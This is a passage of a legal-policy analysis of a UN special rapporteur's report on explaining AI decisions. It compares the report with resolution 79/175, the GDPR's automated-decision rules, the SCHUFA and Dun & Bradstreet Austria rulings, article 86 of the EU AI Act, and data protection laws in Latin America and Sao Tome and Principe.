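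The clearest sign of Brian Nougrères's influence is General Assembly resolution 79/175 of December 2024, which cites the report and borrows from its summary. Her recommendations had mixed success. Governments kept the one on digital literacy and extended it to businesses, but changed its purpose. She wanted citizens to be able to demand respect for their rights, whereas the Assembly wanted to ensure that those rights are respected, which gives citizens a more passive role. Germany UN's *Statement by Germany on the United Nations General Assembly Third Committee Resolution* (2024) highlights the new language on AI and digital literacy but doesn't mention explainability.

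The Assembly didn't take up the recommendation to put explainability into law. It called on States to consider laws that require companies to respect privacy when they design and use AI, and that give people a remedy, including compensation, when companies violate their rights. It called on businesses to tell users how they collect, use, share and keep data, but didn't ask them to explain decisions. A year earlier, the Council had asked more of companies on this point, although it didn't cite the report and the Assembly did.

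In other respects governments went further than Brian Nougrères. They called on States to consider privacy laws with "effective sanctions". They also encouraged States and others to stop using AI applications that cannot operate in line with human rights law, at least until adequate safeguards are in place. This is milder than the ban the High Commissioner had proposed in 2021, but the rapporteur recommended nothing equivalent.

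The Assembly decided to return to the subject at its eighty-first session. According to ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026), that session's Third Committee runs from 1 October to 20 November 2026. In 2024 the committee approved its text in mid-November and the full Assembly adopted it on 17 December, so a new text on the same timetable would reach the Assembly in mid-December 2026.

There is little sign that the report has influenced later UN texts other than resolution 79/175. Brian Nougrères moved on to other subjects, telling the Third Committee that her forthcoming reports would deal with spyware and remedies for violations. Her next report to the Council, A/HRC/55/46, covered remedies, which an applicant needs once an explanation has revealed a mistake. According to the European Union, her March 2026 report on cross-border data collection builds on a proposal she made to the General Assembly in 2024.

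## How does the report relate to data protection law?

Brian Nougrères urges States to write explainability into law. The European Union had already come close to doing this with the GDPR, which requires controllers to give people information about certain automated decisions. She quotes two of the relevant provisions and writes that the guidance she has gathered is "partially aligned" with them, but she doesn't say where the guidance differs.

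### The GDPR's rules

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect them "similarly significantly". One example in the GDPR is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A controller may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When a controller relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

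Under article 13, a bank that collects data from a loan applicant must tell her at that time if it makes decisions of this kind. Article 14 covers data that the bank gets from someone else, and article 15 lets her ask the bank what data it holds about her and how it uses it. All three articles entitle her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and to know the significance and likely consequences of the processing for her.

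Brian Nougrères quotes articles 14 and 15 but doesn't explain article 22, which determines when a controller definitely owes this information.

### The dispute over a right to an explanation

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether "the logic involved" means the reasons a bank refused a particular applicant or only a general account of how the bank scores people.

The best argument for the narrower reading comes from the drafting. Recital 71, one of the introductory paragraphs that set out the GDPR's aims, includes a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have against automated decisions. Article 22 repeats the rights to human intervention, to give a point of view and to contest the decision, but omits the explanation. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create rights by themselves, so the omission looks deliberate. The timing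 in article 13 also supports this reading, because a bank collecting an applicant's data can't give reasons for a decision it hasn't made yet. If the phrase means the same thing in all three articles, it must refer to the general method.

The argument for the broader reading starts from the right to contest. An applicant who doesn't know why the bank refused her can do little more than say she disagrees. Article 22 also introduces its list of safeguards with "at least", so the list is a minimum. The applicant can also use article 15 after the refusal, when the bank does have reasons to give. The drafting argument shows that the legislators avoided stating a right to an explanation in article 22, but without such a right, the right to contest has very little content.

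Brian Nougrères effectively takes the broader view when she says people need explanations to defend themselves. She doesn't mention recital 71 or the dispute, although an explicit right in a European law would have been an obvious precedent for her recommendation.

### When a credit score is a decision

The EU's Court of Justice decided *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as SCHUFA, on 7 December 2023, just over three months after the date of the UN report. SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that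 its clients made the actual decisions.

If SCHUFA was right about that, OQ could not get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to her because it had made no decision, and the lender generally wouldn't have the information. The Court gave this gap as one reason to read article 22 broadly. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. It also held that article 22 prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies, and that the person affected does not have to invoke the prohibition. It left the German court to decide whether Germany's law on scoring provides a valid exception.

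The ruling depends on how lenders behave. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, and Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counts as a decision because of this factual finding. The judgment would be harder to apply to a lender that regularly overrode low scores, and the Court gave no figure for how often a lender would have to do so before the score stopped counting as a decision.

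The SCHUFA judgment partly fills the gap that Brian Nougrères's report left on outside vendors. If a vendor calculates the score and lenders follow it, the vendor now owes the applicant an explanation directly. The judgment doesn't cover what a vendor must tell a bank that buys the software and runs it itself.

### What a company must explain

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing too weak. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. Dun & Bradstreet explained her score only by saying that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

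An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had broken article 15, but the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK sued again. The second court appointed an expert, who said the company should disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to disclose scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true.

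The Court of Justice held that article 15 gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of the result it reached about them. Its main reason, also an argument for the broader side of the dispute, was that people can't properly contest a decision whose reasons they don't understand. The Court also cited recital 71, but it avoided the objection that recitals create no rights by basing the right on article 15, which is binding. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes the result as an entitlement for the person concerned to know how the decision about them was made.

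The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form that shows the person which of their data it used. It can't use the complexity of the process as an excuse. It can't just send a formula or describe every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. For profiling like CK's, the CJEU suggested that a court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have led to a different result.

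That suggestion makes the duty much easier to meet, because a bank can run this kind of test even on a black-box model. The words "actually applied" set a stricter standard, particularly for a bank that lets a language model decide, because the reasons the model writes may not be what influenced its decision.

The Court didn't adopt the expert's list. CK can obtain her own data and check whether it is correct, and the company must explain why its actual assessment differed from the favourable one it showed her. But the judgment doesn't guarantee her enough material to test that explanation herself.

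If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that normally refused access when it would compromise a trade secret, because national law can't fix the outcome of this weighing in advance. This procedure would suit many legal systems outside the EU, but it depends on an authority with the expertise to recognise when a company is exaggerating.

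### How the two standards compare

Brian Nougrères's principle covers more decisions than article 22 of the GDPR. It applies to anyone affected by a decision based on AI, whether or not a human took part and however small the effect. Suppose a loan officer considers the bank's own score, interviews the applicant and then refuses her. The refusal falls within the UN report's principle but probably outside article 22, because the officer made a real judgment. The GDPR is broader in one respect. It covers automated processing of any kind, so a bank couldn't avoid it by arguing that a simple scorecard that adds up points isn't AI.

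The report and the GDPR now differ less on what an explanation must contain than they did in August 2023. Brian Nougrères wants a "truthful" explanation, and the Court requires an account of what the company actually did. But she also wants the explanation to be complete, whereas the Court wants it to be concise and accepts that a company needn't disclose its full algorithm. The Court's version is more practical, though it gives companies more freedom to choose what to omit. Brian Nougrères also expects developers to disclose how reliable their decisions are, which the GDPR's wording about the logic of a decision doesn't clearly require.

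The report differs most from the GDPR in enforcement. It does not create the rights that the GDPR gives people to complain to a data protection authority, challenge the authority's decision in court, sue the controller and claim compensation. Under the GDPR, the authority can also demand the information it needs to investigate.

Even so, the GDPR's remedies can be too slow for someone who needs a loan to buy a particular house. OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018, and when the Court of Justice ruled more than five years later, her case still had to return to Germany. CK won her first case in 2019, but in 2025 an Austrian court still had to settle what the company owed her.

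### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to Brian Nougrères's position on human involvement. Its article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision about them. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, so the right can apply when a loan officer considers a score before refusing a loan. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

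The other conditions in Article 86 of the EU AI Act are stricter than the rapporteur's. The system must be listed in Annex III, which includes credit scoring, but systems for critical infrastructure are excluded. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Article 86 will probably be used mainly for decisions in which a human played a real part.

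Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, but it is doubtful whether anyone can use it yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left article 86 unchanged but postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that no credit-scoring system legally counts as high-risk before then. An applicant could reply that article 86 refers to Annex III directly and that the legislators chose not to postpone it. The bank seems to have the better argument, because the classification rules exempt some systems in Annex III, so being listed there doesn't by itself make a system high-risk.

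Many existing systems may remain exempt even after December 2027. Under the amended Act, the rules will cover high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. The exemption also covers new copies of an existing model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but private companies have no equivalent deadline. On a literal reading, a bank could avoid article 86 indefinitely by keeping its old scoring system.

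Enforcement is also weaker under the AI Act than under the GDPR. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the relevant provisions. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, but the authority need only take the complaint into account in its supervision and need not rule on the individual case. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of certain articles, but not of article 86. Member states must still set penalties for other breaches, so the penalty for refusing to explain a decision may vary by country.

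### Proposed changes to article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed amending the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights organisations, says the proposal would move article 22 away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions", which is how the Court interpreted it in SCHUFA. The change would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. A bank could then more easily defend fully automated lending, though the change wouldn't by itself remove the right to an explanation under article 15.

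Member states have shown little enthusiasm for the proposed change to article 22 of the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) went to national delegations on 20 February for discussion a week later. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft of the first compromise text no longer contained the change. The wider GDPR proposal was still before the Council and the European Parliament on 16 July, when EDRi published *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026).

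### Laws outside the EU

Brian Nougrères cites laws from five other countries as examples of transparency, explainability or both. The table follows her account of them.

| Law | Trigger | What the controller owes | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia, Act 2157 of 2021 | A lender rejects a loan application | The objective reasons, in writing | On request |
| Ecuador, 2021 act, art. 12 | A controller uses automated assessments or decisions | Notice of them, and of the right not to face a solely automated decision | At collection; for data from elsewhere, within 30 days or at first contact, whichever is sooner |
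| Ecuador, art. 20 | A wholly or partly automated decision has legal effects or violates fundamental rights | A reasoned explanation, the criteria, and the types and sources of data | On demand |
| Peru, regulations under Act 29733, art. 72 | A controller uses personal data in a decision process that doesn't involve the person | Notice to the person | Without delay |
| Sao Tome and Principe, Act 3/2016, art. 11 | A person asks for access to their data | The reasons behind the automated processing | On request |
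| Sao Tome and Principe, art. 21 | A controller plans wholly or partly automated processing | Written notice to the data protection agency | No more than eight days before it starts |
| Uruguay, Act 18331, art. 13 | A controller evaluates someone automatically for a decision with significant legal effects | The criteria, processes and software | Before collection; for data from elsewhere, within five business days of a request |
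| Uruguay, art. 16 | Such a decision affects the person | The criteria and the program used | After the decision |

Ecuador's article 20 is the closest to what Brian Nougrères recommends. It covers partly automated decisions, requires reasons and lets people contest the outcome, though with some exceptions. But it applies only to decisions that have legal effects or violate fundamental rights, which could be a problem for a loan applicant. If a bank argued that refusing her a contract had no legal effect, she would have to show that the refusal violated her fundamental rights. The GDPR avoids this problem by including decisions that affect people "similarly significantly".

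Colombia's rule is the simplest and may be the most useful to a rejected loan applicant. It applies whether a computer or a person rejected the application, so she doesn't have to find out which. But it is hardly a rule about AI, and it doesn't help someone whom an algorithm turns down for a job.

Peru's rule is much weaker. It requires the controller to inform people but, as quoted in the report, doesn't require reasons. The underlying act also exempts decisions made while negotiating a contract, which could easily include a loan application, although the person can still defend their point of view. The notice to the agency in Sao Tome and Principe could help a regulator find risky systems, but it doesn't inform the people affected. Several countries had legislated on the subject by 2023, but their laws don't amount to a shared right to an explanation.

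Brian Nougrères gives Uruguay's act two different numbers, 18831 and 18331, of which the second is correct. Her account of Peru is out of date because new regulations, Supreme Decree 016-2024-JUS, took effect in March 2025 and replaced the ones she quotes. She doesn't mention Chile, which passed a new data protection law, Law 21.719, in 2024. It includes a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, and its entry into force was set for 1 December 2026. The bill dates from 2017, six years before her report.
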